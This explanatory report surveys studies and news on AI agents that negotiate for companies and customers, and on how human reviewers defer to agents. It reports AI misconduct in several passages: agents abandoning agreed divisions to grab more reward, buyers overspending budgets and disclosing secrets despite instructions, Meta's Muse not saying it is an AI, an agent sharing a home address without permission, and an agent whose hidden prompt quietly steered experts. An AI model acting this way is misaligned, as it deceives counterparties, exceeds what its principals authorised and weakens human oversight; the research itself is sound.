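The agents almost always reached a deal, and the deals wasted little of the possible surplus. But the agents took more than twice as many rounds as the benchmark, and this delay reduced the surplus by between 21% and 34% of the possible total, depending on the discount factors. The strongest models took the longest, so their advantage disappears when delay is taken into account.

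Delay may matter less to a real company than it seems. A round between two agents takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test, not an estimate of the loss from waiting. If a company loses nothing during three quick rounds, the figures that ignore delay are the better guide.

The loss-making contracts are a more serious problem. Nearly all of them involved GPT-4o-mini, with a rate of 36.2%, or Qwen2.5-14B, with 20.0%. Neither model reasons before it answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the other model in the weakest group, does reason and had a rate of 2.9%. The two worst models are also the oldest, so the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of age.

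In 109 of 138 loss-making contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. For example, a low-demand buyer could easily assume that 40 units at $60 will bring in $2,400 and agree to pay $2,300. But on average about four units will go unsold, so the expected revenue is $2,161, which is $139 less than the payment. The buyer had every figure it needed, so a lack of ability is a more likely cause than missing information, although the model may have worked out the profit correctly and ignored the rule against losses. Liang and Xu recommend that a program check the profit before a weak model commits to anything.

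### Who got the surplus

Checking an agent's profit would not show how much of the surplus it had left to the other side. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. It was 91% for Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max.

Liang and Xu then had the three companies' strongest models negotiate with each other. As a seller, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. All 1,440 of these negotiations ended in a deal, and only three contracts lost money, so Qwen3-Max would have looked nearly faultless if judged by deals and losses alone.

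In Project Deal, the stronger Claude model got better prices, and Liang and Xu found the same pattern among OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 selling to GPT-5 mini, while GPT-5 mini earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2. The pattern doesn't hold across companies, since Qwen3-Max sold poorly. A firm would therefore have to test an agent against the models its suppliers use.

The agents also used too little of their leverage. When delay hurts the buyer much more than the seller, the seller can hold out, and the buyer's benchmark share of the surplus is only 13%. In the models' negotiations, the buyer got 40%. When delay hurts the seller more, the buyer's benchmark share is 91%, but it got 71%. Results for all nine models were closer to an equal split than the benchmark, although both agents knew exactly how much delay hurt the other. The game ends with the contract, so conceding more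 than necessary brings no later reward, although it might with a real supplier.

A related weakness was that the sellers' opening offers averaged about 60 units, which is halfway between the two levels of demand and right for neither. It is better to open with an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, because the seller can then learn the buyer's level of demand from its answer.

Instructions affected the results in this study, unlike the instructions to negotiate aggressively in Project Deal. A principal can tell its agent to act as if waiting costs more or less than it does. When the true cost of waiting was low, five of the nine models did better as buyers if their instructions overstated it, while every model did best as a seller with the true figure. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to the stated costs of waiting. However, all the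 factors in their design together explain only 15% of the total variation, so most of the difference between negotiations has other causes.

### A good exchange of concessions

Price is only one term of most contracts. Suppose the supplier's draft offers the furniture workshop its hinges in three weeks and lets it pay 60 days after delivery. The workshop wants them sooner, and the supplier wants its money sooner. Each change has a different value to the two sides:

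| Change to the draft | Workshop | Supplier | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery in one week | +£600 | −£200 | +£400 |
| Payment on delivery | −£150 | +£400 | +£250 |
| Both changes | +£450 | +£200 | +£650 |
| Halfway on both | +£225 | +£100 | +£325 |

In the best exchange, each side gives way completely on the term that matters less to it. Meeting halfway on both terms creates only half as much value, even though it looks fair (assuming the values change evenly with time). If the supplier grants faster delivery and asks for nothing, the surplus still grows by £400, but the supplier ends up £200 worse off. A supplier that knows how badly the workshop needs the hinges should at least ask for payment on delivery in return.

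*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce study, tested whether agents make such exchanges. Two agents built on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B bargained over ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, model and warranty. How much each term mattered to each side varied randomly between negotiations. In some negotiations, one or both agents also received a list ranking the other side's priorities as critical, important or flexible.

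The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition. They scored each side's deal from 0, its point of walking away, to 1, its ideal contract:

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both sides | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

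Giving the list to the seller alone helped the buyer. The published standard errors suggest the buyer's gain is real, while the seller's loss could be due to chance. Sellers got no visible benefit from knowing what buyers wanted.

To check whether the agents had ignored the list, Cosentino and colleagues had a model read each agent's written reasoning and extract its beliefs about the other side. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers scored above 0.7 out of 1 for accuracy on the seller's main priorities. This is a modest achievement because their prompts contained the answers, but agents without the list also did better than chance, so the agents had noticed what the other side wanted.

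The researchers then compared each offer with the same agent's previous one and calculated two numbers:

concession = sum over terms of max(0, d × Δ)

own gain = average of s × Δ over the agent's most important terms

Δ is the change in a term between the two offers. The value of d is +1 if the agent believes the other side wants that term to go up and −1 if it believes they want it to go down. The sign of s shows the agent's own preference in the same way. A good exchange concedes a minor term and improves a major one, so both numbers should be positive.

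Agents usually gained almost nothing, or lost, when they made a concession. They gained least when they had the list and the other side didn't. Sellers often behaved like the hinge supplier that speeds up delivery for nothing. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior sold at prices within $1,000 of other sellers' prices.

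The own-gain measure counts only improvements in the same offer, so it would leave out a favour that the other side returned in its next message. The final prices suggest that buyers seldom returned sellers' favours in this way.

Opening prices appear to have acted as anchors. In 123 sales of the same type of car, the final price had little to do with how much either side cared about price, but it was correlated with the first price anyone mentioned. The researchers did not vary the opening price, so the correlation doesn't prove that it caused the final price.

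Finally, Cosentino and colleagues required agents to write down a concession, a demand in return and a complete package before every offer. This did not bring the deals measurably closer to the best available ones. The share of informed negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. This rise may be chance, because the condition with no lists and no template, which was run in both experiments, ended without a deal 13% of the time in one and 5% in the other.

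Missing information can't explain these results, because the sellers had the facts and referred to them in their reasoning. A general eagerness to please doesn't fully explain them either, since the same model, as buyer, tended to hold back what the other side wanted. Cosentino and colleagues suggest training models on entire negotiations instead of single replies. If that taught sellers to ask for something in return, it would support the training explanation.

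### How people handled the same house sale

Unlike the Salesforce study, which had no human negotiators, *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people who had negotiated the same house sale in an earlier experiment. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. The models' median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500, so their buyers got most of the surplus.

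The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer in round x = d + b × tanh(a × x − c)

The value d is the centre of the offers, which the study calls the anchor. The value b is half the distance the negotiator is willing to move, a is the speed of the move and c shifts its timing. For people, d was close to $230,000 on both sides. For every model playing the buyer, it was $225,000, the seller's minimum. But the buyer prompts printed in the paper give $225,000 as the target price, so these models may have been following instructions. Human buyers also made most of their concessions in a short burst, while models playing the buyer conceded more steadily.

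In their more informative test, Shah and colleagues varied the seller's bargaining power by telling some sellers that demand for the house was strong and others that they had to sell during a recession. When the prompt included details of the house, OpenAI's o4-mini sold it for a median of $226,300 as the strong seller and $235,000 as the weak one, although the stronger seller should get the higher price. GPT-4o-mini sold for $225,000 in all six versions of the scenario.

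The paper tested only four small, older models, all from OpenAI, so its claim that better models do not negotiate better goes well beyond its evidence. The newer models in Liang and Xu's study did respond to leverage, though too weakly, and the stronger ones wasted less in their deals. The four OpenAI models still differed from people in an interesting way. Listening and asking about the other side's needs made up 30% of people's strategies but less than 5% of each model's.

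### Why the rate of deals misleads

Companies can easily count how many negotiations end in a deal, but this number is a poor measure of how well their agents negotiate. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain over a price with a program whose limits and behaviour the researchers knew exactly, so they could measure how much of the bargaining zone each agent won.

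Each model took part in 1,800 negotiations. These are some of the results for those in which a deal was possible, with failed negotiations counted as zero in the last column:

| | Rate of deals | Share won per deal | Average share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
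| Simple fixed rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |

The fixed rule is a short program that moves 30% of the remaining way towards its limit with each offer. It closed as many deals as any model but won little more than half as much as the best model. If the bargaining zone is £1,000 wide, Claude Opus 4.6 wins £694 on average. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, closes slightly more deals but wins £522. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.AI, failed to close about one in twenty possible deals and still came second.

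Zhang and colleagues also tested why each agent fell short of a calculated best strategy. In some negotiations they told the agent the exact probabilities of the other side's possible limits, urgency and manner, and in others they told it the other side's actual limits, urgency and manner. For Claude Opus 4.7, the probabilities closed only 1% of the gap, but the actual facts closed all of it, so it mainly lacked information. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from either, which means it lacked the ability to use the information. In other tests, though, revealing hidden facts closed only a limited part of the gap even for leading models.

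This result differs from that of the Salesforce study, where information did not help the side that had it, but the tasks also differed. An agent that knows the lowest price a supplier will take only has to ask for it, whereas an agent with a ranked list of priorities still has to work out a good trade.

The models also responded badly to tone. In some versions, the program's messages hinted honestly at whether it was likely to concede, and in others they revealed little. All 13 models won a smaller share of the bargaining zone when given the hints, by 1 to 6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much, which may partly explain why warm agents did well in the MIT competition.

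### Agreements that the agents did not keep

A supplier also has to deliver what it agreed to. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested whether agents keep their word in a game about sharing resources. Two agents discussed how to divide a limited stock of materials, which each needed for its own projects. Each then privately submitted an order. If the orders together exceeded the stock, neither agent earned anything. Each pair played four rounds, and the researchers used only problems that every model could solve alone.

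The agents' orders exceeded the stock in 15.7% of 2,880 rounds. A model judge found that an agent had abandoned an agreement in 17.1% of all rounds, and in 41.7% of the rounds where orders exceeded the stock. These two percentages are rough, because the judge's labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers. Some agents worked out a new division when they placed their orders, without mentioning the one they had just proposed. Others proposed a plan, got their partner's consent and then ordered more than agreed to get a higher reward.

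More information did little to prevent broken agreements. When Yao and colleagues showed one pair of models each other's projects from the start, misunderstandings about the partner fell from 37.5% of rounds to 1.0%, but broken agreements only fell from 14.8% to 13.8%. Talking still helped the agents stay within the stock. With the most conflicting goals, they did so in 69.5% of rounds when they could talk, compared with 21.8% when they couldn't.

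None of the three models in the game was its developer's strongest. Unlike a supply contract, the game also did not bind the agents to what they had said, so it is most relevant to informal promises, such as a supplier's assurance that the hinges will go out on Friday. If an agent makes that promise and another system or a later session schedules the delivery, somebody has to make sure the promise is passed on.

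### Agents that already buy for companies

MIT Sloan names Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone as firms that use AI agents for supplier deals at scale. Liang and Xu write that Walmart uses agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate with thousands of suppliers. These agents handle "tail spend", the many small purchases that a company's own buyers have no time to negotiate one by one. An agent could be useful for these purchases even if it negotiates worse than a good human buyer, because they often wouldn't be negotiated otherwise.

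The evidence that these agents get good terms is thin. MIT Sloan gives no results, and Liang and Xu rely on Pactum's own website for the Walmart example and on vendors' pages for similar systems at Boeing and BP. These pages show that vendors sell such systems. To show that the agents get good terms, an independent study would have to compare their contracts with what human buyers, or no negotiation, would have achieved.

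According to Liang and Xu, systems like Pactum's work with set contract terms, permitted ranges and fallback rules. Commercial systems may also check offers against a cost database, pass difficult cases to a person and require human approval before signing. An agent of this kind can choose a payment term between 30 and 60 days, for example, but people have already approved that range.

The term "AI agent" can therefore describe very different systems. A scripted system follows rules that people wrote in advance. It might ask for 60 days to pay, offer 45 if the supplier refuses, and call in a human buyer if the supplier refuses again. A language model may only word these offers politely, in which case the people who wrote the rules decide how hard to press. If the model chooses the offers itself, the weaknesses found in these experiments could affect the company's negotiations. Liang and Xu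 call Pactum's agents language-model agents, but the ranges and fallback rules suggest that people make many of the decisions beforehand.

Scripts have weaknesses too. The fixed rule in the test by Zhang and colleagues never broke its limits, but it won much less than the leading models. The rule was deliberately crude, and a company's own rules could be far better. Liang and Xu left out all such safeguards to see how the models bargain by themselves, so their 19.2% rate of loss-making contracts is not an estimate of how often companies lose money with these systems.

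### Beyond the price

Like the MIT competition, most of these experiments leave out the long-term relationship between a company and its supplier. Zhang and colleagues linked some negotiations into a series, in which the agents kept their cash and their beliefs about each supplier. The five best models survived every series, while GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of them. But the researchers measured success in cash. No experiment cited here tests whether a supplier will raise its prices next year, or put another customer first when stock runs short, after an agent has bargained hard with it.

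A negotiator also has to judge what to leave out of a written message. In the house sale, several models playing the seller revealed their lowest acceptable price early, despite instructions not to. If a buyer admits in an email that a late order was its own mistake, or hints at a large order next year, the supplier could cite that email in a dispute long after both sides have signed. None of these experiments tests whether a model would notice that such things are better said by phone or left unsaid.

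Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models would walk away. In a third of the negotiations, the buyer's highest price was below the seller's lowest, so no deal could suit both. Twelve of the 13 models never agreed to a deal in this situation, and the other did so in 0.17% of cases. The program never accepted a price outside its own limit, so the agent could only make a deal by breaking the limit in its instructions. Keeping to a stated limit is useful, but a company's real limit often depends on circumstances. If the workshop has a wedding order due, it might sensibly pay £5,300 for hinges that are normally worth £5,000 to it. It might also turn down an offer of £4,600 from a supplier that has missed its last three delivery dates.

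If a supplier demanded, for example, a promise to buy from no one else for two years, a human buyer would often ask a manager. The agents in these experiments could make an offer, accept one or let the talks fail, but they had nobody to ask. The experiments therefore can't show whether an agent would recognise that such a demand needs a decision from its principal.

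## Personal agents that deal with companies for a customer

Unlike the agents in the supply experiments, a personal agent can consult the person it works for. Meta launched one called Muse in September 2026. *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a column in The Business Times, describes how Muse found the columnist a cheaper plan from their own internet provider. Muse then offered to phone the company and "ask for the retention team", the staff who try to keep customers from leaving.

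According to Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you*, Muse finds the number, decides which details to mention, works through the menus and waits on hold. Deciding what to mention takes judgement. For example, if Muse says the customer will leave unless the price falls, the provider may cancel her contract instead. Gulf News' *Meta tests humans to handle some calls* explains that she gets a transcript and a summary only after the call.

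### The people who made Muse's calls

Soon after the launch, Meta gave half of its employees a version of Muse that could pass a request to a trained contractor, who then made the call. The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report based on internal posts, explains that Meta wanted to overcome problems with the AI's calls. One employee had complained that his insurance company kept hanging up after hearing that the caller was an AI.

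A Meta vice-president wrote that, in some tests, human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%, from a "lower percentage" for the AI. Reuters doesn't give the AI's rate or say what counted as success, so a call that cut a bill by $5 might count as much as one that cut it by $20.

Some employees objected that contractors could hear sensitive information. One warned that Meta was "one bug away" from leaking unnecessary details to them. Meta had promoted Muse partly on its security, with a separate cloud computer for each user, and critics inside the company thought the human callers undermined this. Human callers can show bad judgement too. Another employee had asked Muse to negotiate his internet and cable bill, and found from the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference.

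The vice-president apologised, admitted that Meta should have told people about the contractors first, and said it had withdrawn the feature for now. A spokesperson called the employees' response "overwhelmingly positive" and said Meta was testing the feature to improve it before any release.

Google's Duplex service relied on people in a similar way, although it handled only a few narrow tasks, such as restaurant bookings. According to Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, human callers began about a quarter of its calls in 2019, and people had to step in on 15% of the rest. People took part in about 36% of the calls overall.

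### When companies refuse to talk to an AI

An insurer that hangs up on Muse has not given it a chance to show good or bad judgement. If companies refuse a share r of an agent's calls, and the agent succeeds in a share s of the others, then

success rate = (1 − r) × s

Suppose that companies hang up on 20% of the agent's calls and it succeeds in 95% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 76%, compared with a human caller's 96%, even though it does almost as well as the human when someone will talk to it. An agent that nobody refuses but that mishandles 24% of its calls has the same success rate. To tell these cases apart, Meta could have human callers read out Muse's words. If those calls succeeded as often as human callers' usual calls, the refusals would be the problem.

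Some companies hang up on agents because they are tired of spam and bots, according to Tom's Guide. Others refuse to deal with agents because they could lose money, and better judgement by the agent wouldn't remove that reason. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* reports that Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase have banned agents from making transactions for customers. Neale Mahoney, an economist at Stanford, told CBS that firms block agents because agents make it harder for them to increase revenue. Clubic's *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards* cites a Business Insider estimate that American car and home insurers would lose $2.8 billion a year if 5% of customers used an agent and got a 10% lower price.

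An agent that calls a company has to decide how to introduce itself. Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026) points out that in a recreated call to a Volvo dealership, Muse said it was calling on a customer's behalf and transcribing the conversation, but didn't explicitly say it was an AI. If people are less likely to hang up on an agent that leaves out that it is an AI, training it to complete calls may also train it to be less open.

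NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) gives a clearer example of bad judgement. One user said his agent gave his home address to a Facebook Marketplace buyer without permission. A buyer collecting an item needs an address eventually, but the agent could have asked first.

The complaints about Muse's calls date from September. In October, Meta announced new models that would soon power more of Muse, starting with paying subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Sends Its AI Agent After Denied Insurance Claims*. The calls may therefore have improved by November, when Meta opened the feature to all paying subscribers in the United States.

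### What customers have saved

Some customers have saved money this way. Clubic reports that an engineer, AJ Stuyvenberg, had ChatGPT negotiate with Verizon, his internet provider. After just over an hour of live chat, his monthly bill fell from $94.99 to $69.99. He also received a $47.50 credit, for a total saving of $347.50 over a year.

However, Comcast had already offered him a faster connection for $50 a month, so he will pay about $190 more over the year for a slower service. Staying may still have been sensible, because switching takes time and trouble. But only he knows how much he would pay to avoid that, so an agent can't work out his reservation price from the two bills alone.

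Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston, gave Muse access to his inbox. NEPM reports that Muse noticed that some shirts he had bought for about $70 were now on sale, and suggested asking the shop to match the lower price. The shop refused. Muse then suggested wording to ask for a one-time exception, and Lindsey got $54.11 back. Muse was right to suggest asking again, since another polite message took him almost no effort.

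Stories like these don't show how often agents succeed, because people who saved nothing are less likely to appear in them. Some of the agents also have human help. The founder of Wajo, whose agent negotiates healthcare costs among other things, told CBS that such systems are "still very hybrid", with people on call to take over.

### A simulated market with budgets

Companies may use their own agents to deal with customers' agents. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated such a market in *The Automated but Risky Game*, using nine models. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself. The models bargained over 50 real products, drawn from a set of electronic devices, vehicles and properties.

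Both agents received the retail price. Only the seller received the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer received its budget. The buyer made the first offer, and the two could bargain for up to 30 rounds. GPT-4o recorded the latest price in each round and decided whether the buyer had accepted it.

The researchers repeated each negotiation with five budgets. For a phone that retails at $1,000 and costs the seller $600, these would be $1,200, $1,000, $800, $600 and $480. With $480, no price suits both sides, so the buyer should walk away. The instructions told buyers to get the lowest price they could and reject anything over budget, and told sellers never to sell below cost. The models broke these limits at the following rates:

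| | Went over budget as buyer | Sold below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

No buyer went over budget when it had at least the retail price to spend. If the overall rates weight the five budgets equally, Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in about 20% of negotiations with the three budgets below that price.

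GPT-4o-mini went over its budget least often but had one of the worst records for loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations. Comparing a price with a budget is much easier than working out what an order will earn.

Some buyers paid more than the retail price, mostly when they had the largest budget. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini avoided this, while the other four models did it to some degree. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues read, the seller often asked early on how much the buyer could spend. Many buyers answered, although they had been told not to reveal their budget unless necessary, and the seller then used the figure as an anchor. A buyer with $1,200 might pay $1,150 for the $1,000 phone, and checking only that it stayed within budget would miss the overpayment.

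Other negotiations reached the 30-round limit without an agreement or a refusal. This deadlock was most common among weaker buyers with small budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, which kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum. Lindsey's refund shows that a first refusal isn't always final, so there is no simple rule for when to stop. But a competent shopper would give up long before the thirtieth round.

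Buyers with more money also settled too early. Their average discount fell as their budgets rose, and it differed by nearly nine percentage points between the best and worst budget levels. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a buyer with $800 needs a discount of at least 20% to buy the $1,000 phone within budget. But sellers did accept such prices, so buyers with larger budgets could probably have paid less too. Zhu and colleagues found that these buyers tended to accept any price below their budget.

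The model a company uses may matter more to a customer than the model the customer uses. The average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points between selling models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by at most 2.6 points between buying models when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

### The buyer with $500

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article about this research, describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000. The buyer's agent agreed to pay $900, which was 10% below the normal price but 80% over the budget.

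The experiment's instructions gave the agent the budget and required it to reject any higher price, so missing information can't explain why it accepted a price of $900 on a budget of $500. Comparing those numbers takes hardly any judgement. A program that checked the price before the agent accepted could have stopped the deal, and so could a payment card with a $500 limit.

Deciding what to do instead is harder. If the example used one of the experiment's five budgets, the $500 was either the seller's full cost or 80% of it, so the cost was $500 or $625 and a deal within budget was barely possible at best. The right decision in the experiment was to refuse $900. The simulated agents couldn't consult the buyer, but a human assistant would probably also have phoned to ask whether an older model would do. Many buyers would also have wanted to hear about an offer of $510.

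It is also unclear who would bear the loss. Ifrim (2025), in *[Video interview] Agentic commerce*, explains that current payment systems could leave the merchant responsible for a purchase the customer never intended. Card networks may find it hard to settle such disputes because they see the total paid but not the item. By contrast, according to NEPM, the terms of Wells Fargo, an American bank, make customers who give an agent their login solely responsible for what it does.

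The newest models in the experiment are from early 2025 and GPT-3.5 is much older, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. Leading models can probably keep to a budget now, since the newer ones that Zhang and colleagues tested almost never went over theirs. They may still reveal the budget, as Rowan's cowboy agent did in Project Deal.

### Anthropic's questions for lawyers

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate. According to NDTV Profit, the company wanted to know how lawyers represent clients while honouring fair outcomes. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment, so it is not publicly known which rules the company will adopt, if any.

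The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями* lists the main questions: how insistent agents should be, when they should ask the user for confirmation, and how far they should trust other agents. Anthropic has also considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* compares this document to a power of attorney.

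Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* explains that in France, a person who acts under a mandate can do nothing outside its terms. A signed document could likewise fix what an AI agent may buy, how much it may spend, which details it may share and whether it may sign a contract. If the agent then pays $900 with a $500 limit, the document shows that the customer didn't authorise the payment. But it doesn't make the agent obey. Written limits didn't stop Zhu and colleagues' buyers from overspending, so spending limits need a separate check.

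How hard the agent should press is more difficult to write down. Realtid notes that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price. That duty is fairly easy to check because shares have a market price, but there is no such price for one customer's internet bill. A lawyer must pursue the client's interests without lying about the facts, but normally doesn't have to press for every possible advantage. A mandate can set similar limits, such as a ban on threatening to cancel unless the customer would do it. The agent still has to judge whether the person on the phone has reached the lowest price she can offer or has only read out the first line of a script.

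A signature can help build trust by confirming who authorised each agent. This might reassure a company that hangs up because it fears fraud, but not one that hangs up because agents cost it money. A signed document also can't prove that a "final offer" is final, and it would harm the customer if it revealed their limit to the company, so the proof of authority should be separate from the customer's private instructions. Too much suspicion also has drawbacks, as Claude Fable 5.2 showed when it ran its simulated shop too timidly.

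An agent may also have divided loyalties. A lawyer normally can't represent both sides of a negotiation, but one company's model might well do so. Lindsay Owens of the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative told CBS that companies could steer users towards products that earn the companies a commission. A mandate could forbid this, but the customer would struggle to tell from the result whether it had happened. Human brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers have suggested something similar for agents, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

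Lawyers generally have to pass on a settlement offer and let the client decide, unless the client has already said what to accept. A customer could likewise authorise her agent to accept any internet bill under $70. Suppose the provider then offers $68 with a two-year contract. The offer is within the limit, but if she moves house next spring, it could cost her $200 to leave early. The agent should ask her if

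p × L > c

where p is the chance that she would refuse the offer, L is what accepting it would cost her in that case, and c is the cost of interrupting her. If an interruption costs her the equivalent of $2, the agent should ask whenever it puts p above 1%.

The mandate can set c and list some terms that the agent must always ask about, but the agent has to estimate p during the call. If it is as overconfident as the programming agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested, it will ask too rarely. If it asks about everything, it will save the customer little time, and she may start approving its requests without reading them.

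## Human review put to the test

In human review, a person inspects an AI's output or proposed action and can change or stop it before it takes effect. A customer who approves her agent's requests without reading them is not really reviewing them. Companies and lawmakers rely on human review to catch models' errors. Experiments show that reviewers catch some errors but adopt a model's judgement more readily than they realise.

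### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that post, using decisions that have more than one defensible answer.

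Fifty specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end it.

The analysts had to make four choices of method. They could measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of cost. They also had to decide how to weight the data, and whether their estimate should cover all the cooperative's farms or only those in the programme. The fourth choice was how to compare farms, and Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the two options as "levels adjustment" and "difference-in-differences". Difference-in-differences compares changes over time. If yields rose from 5.0 to 5.5 tonnes on farms in the programme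 and from 4.0 to 4.3 on the others, the difference in the changes is 0.2 tonnes. An analyst who compares levels starts from the final gap of 1.2 tonnes and adjusts it for other differences between the farms, and may well arrive at a different figure.

For each choice, a coin toss that the analysts did not know about decided which option the agent would argue for. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that a hidden system prompt told the agent to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

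The reviewers chose the agent's option 86% of the time. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, the share was 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for the choice of farms.

An analyst who ignored the agent would still agree with a coin toss half the time, so 50% is the figure to compare this with. Suppose the agent settles a share c of the choices, and the analysts would make the rest the same way whatever it argued. Then

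share that follows the agent = c + (1 − c) / 2

With 86% following, c is 0.72, which matches the 72-percentage-point effect that Herdağdelen and colleagues report. Assuming that nobody picked an option because the agent opposed it, nearly three in four choices would therefore have gone the other way if the coin had landed differently.

Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. When the agent then argued for the other option, they changed sides 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

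The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured expansion, compared with 36% when it did not. After adjustment for differences between the analysts, the gap was 17 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that this p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value.

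When the analysts made their recommendation, they had an estimate to compare with a threshold of 3% to 4% improvement. But their earlier choices had helped to produce that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme using only the methodological options the agent had favoured. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

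### What the analysts said afterwards

Most analysts remembered their decisions accurately after the task. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had influenced those who gave it more credit.

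A manager who questioned these analysts about each choice would have heard informed reasons that they believed. She could not have known from their answers that, if the coin had landed the other way, they would probably have defended the other option just as well an hour later.

TecnoAndroid objects that following a sound argument does not mean giving up one's independence. This is fair for a single analyst, since both options were defensible and the agent argued honestly. The study also had no group in which a human colleague argued for the same options, so it can't show whether people defer more to an agent than to a persuasive person.

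The objection has less force when many people use the same model. When a hundred teams reach the same conclusion, their agreement is good evidence if they chose their methods independently, but if they all worked with a model that prefers one method, it may partly reflect that preference. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) suggests that models have such preferences even without a hidden prompt. It found that agents can reach different conclusions from the same data because of prior beliefs that appear neither in the task nor in the record of the decision.

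Anthropic's researchers strengthened the agent's preferences so that they could measure the effect, and an agent that mentions both options in passing may sway people less. The experiment covered only one task, one profession and one model, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun. These are reasons to doubt that the figure would be exactly 86% elsewhere, but the gap from 50% is too large to make it likely that the analysts ignored the agent.

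The 50 analysts who used the agent also worked faster and made fewer serious errors of method than the 11 who worked without AI. They took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90, and 3 of them made serious errors, compared with 6 of the 11. The difference in errors is probably not due to chance, but the 11 had chosen to work without AI and were less experienced on average, so the agent may not be the reason for it. If it was, the agent helped analysts avoid plainly wrong methods but also made them less independent when several methods were reasonable.

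### When a person improves on the model

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that compared people and AI working together with each working alone. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as small, and was concentrated in tasks where people made decisions. There were signs of a gain in tasks where people created something, such as a text, but only about a tenth of the results came from those tasks.

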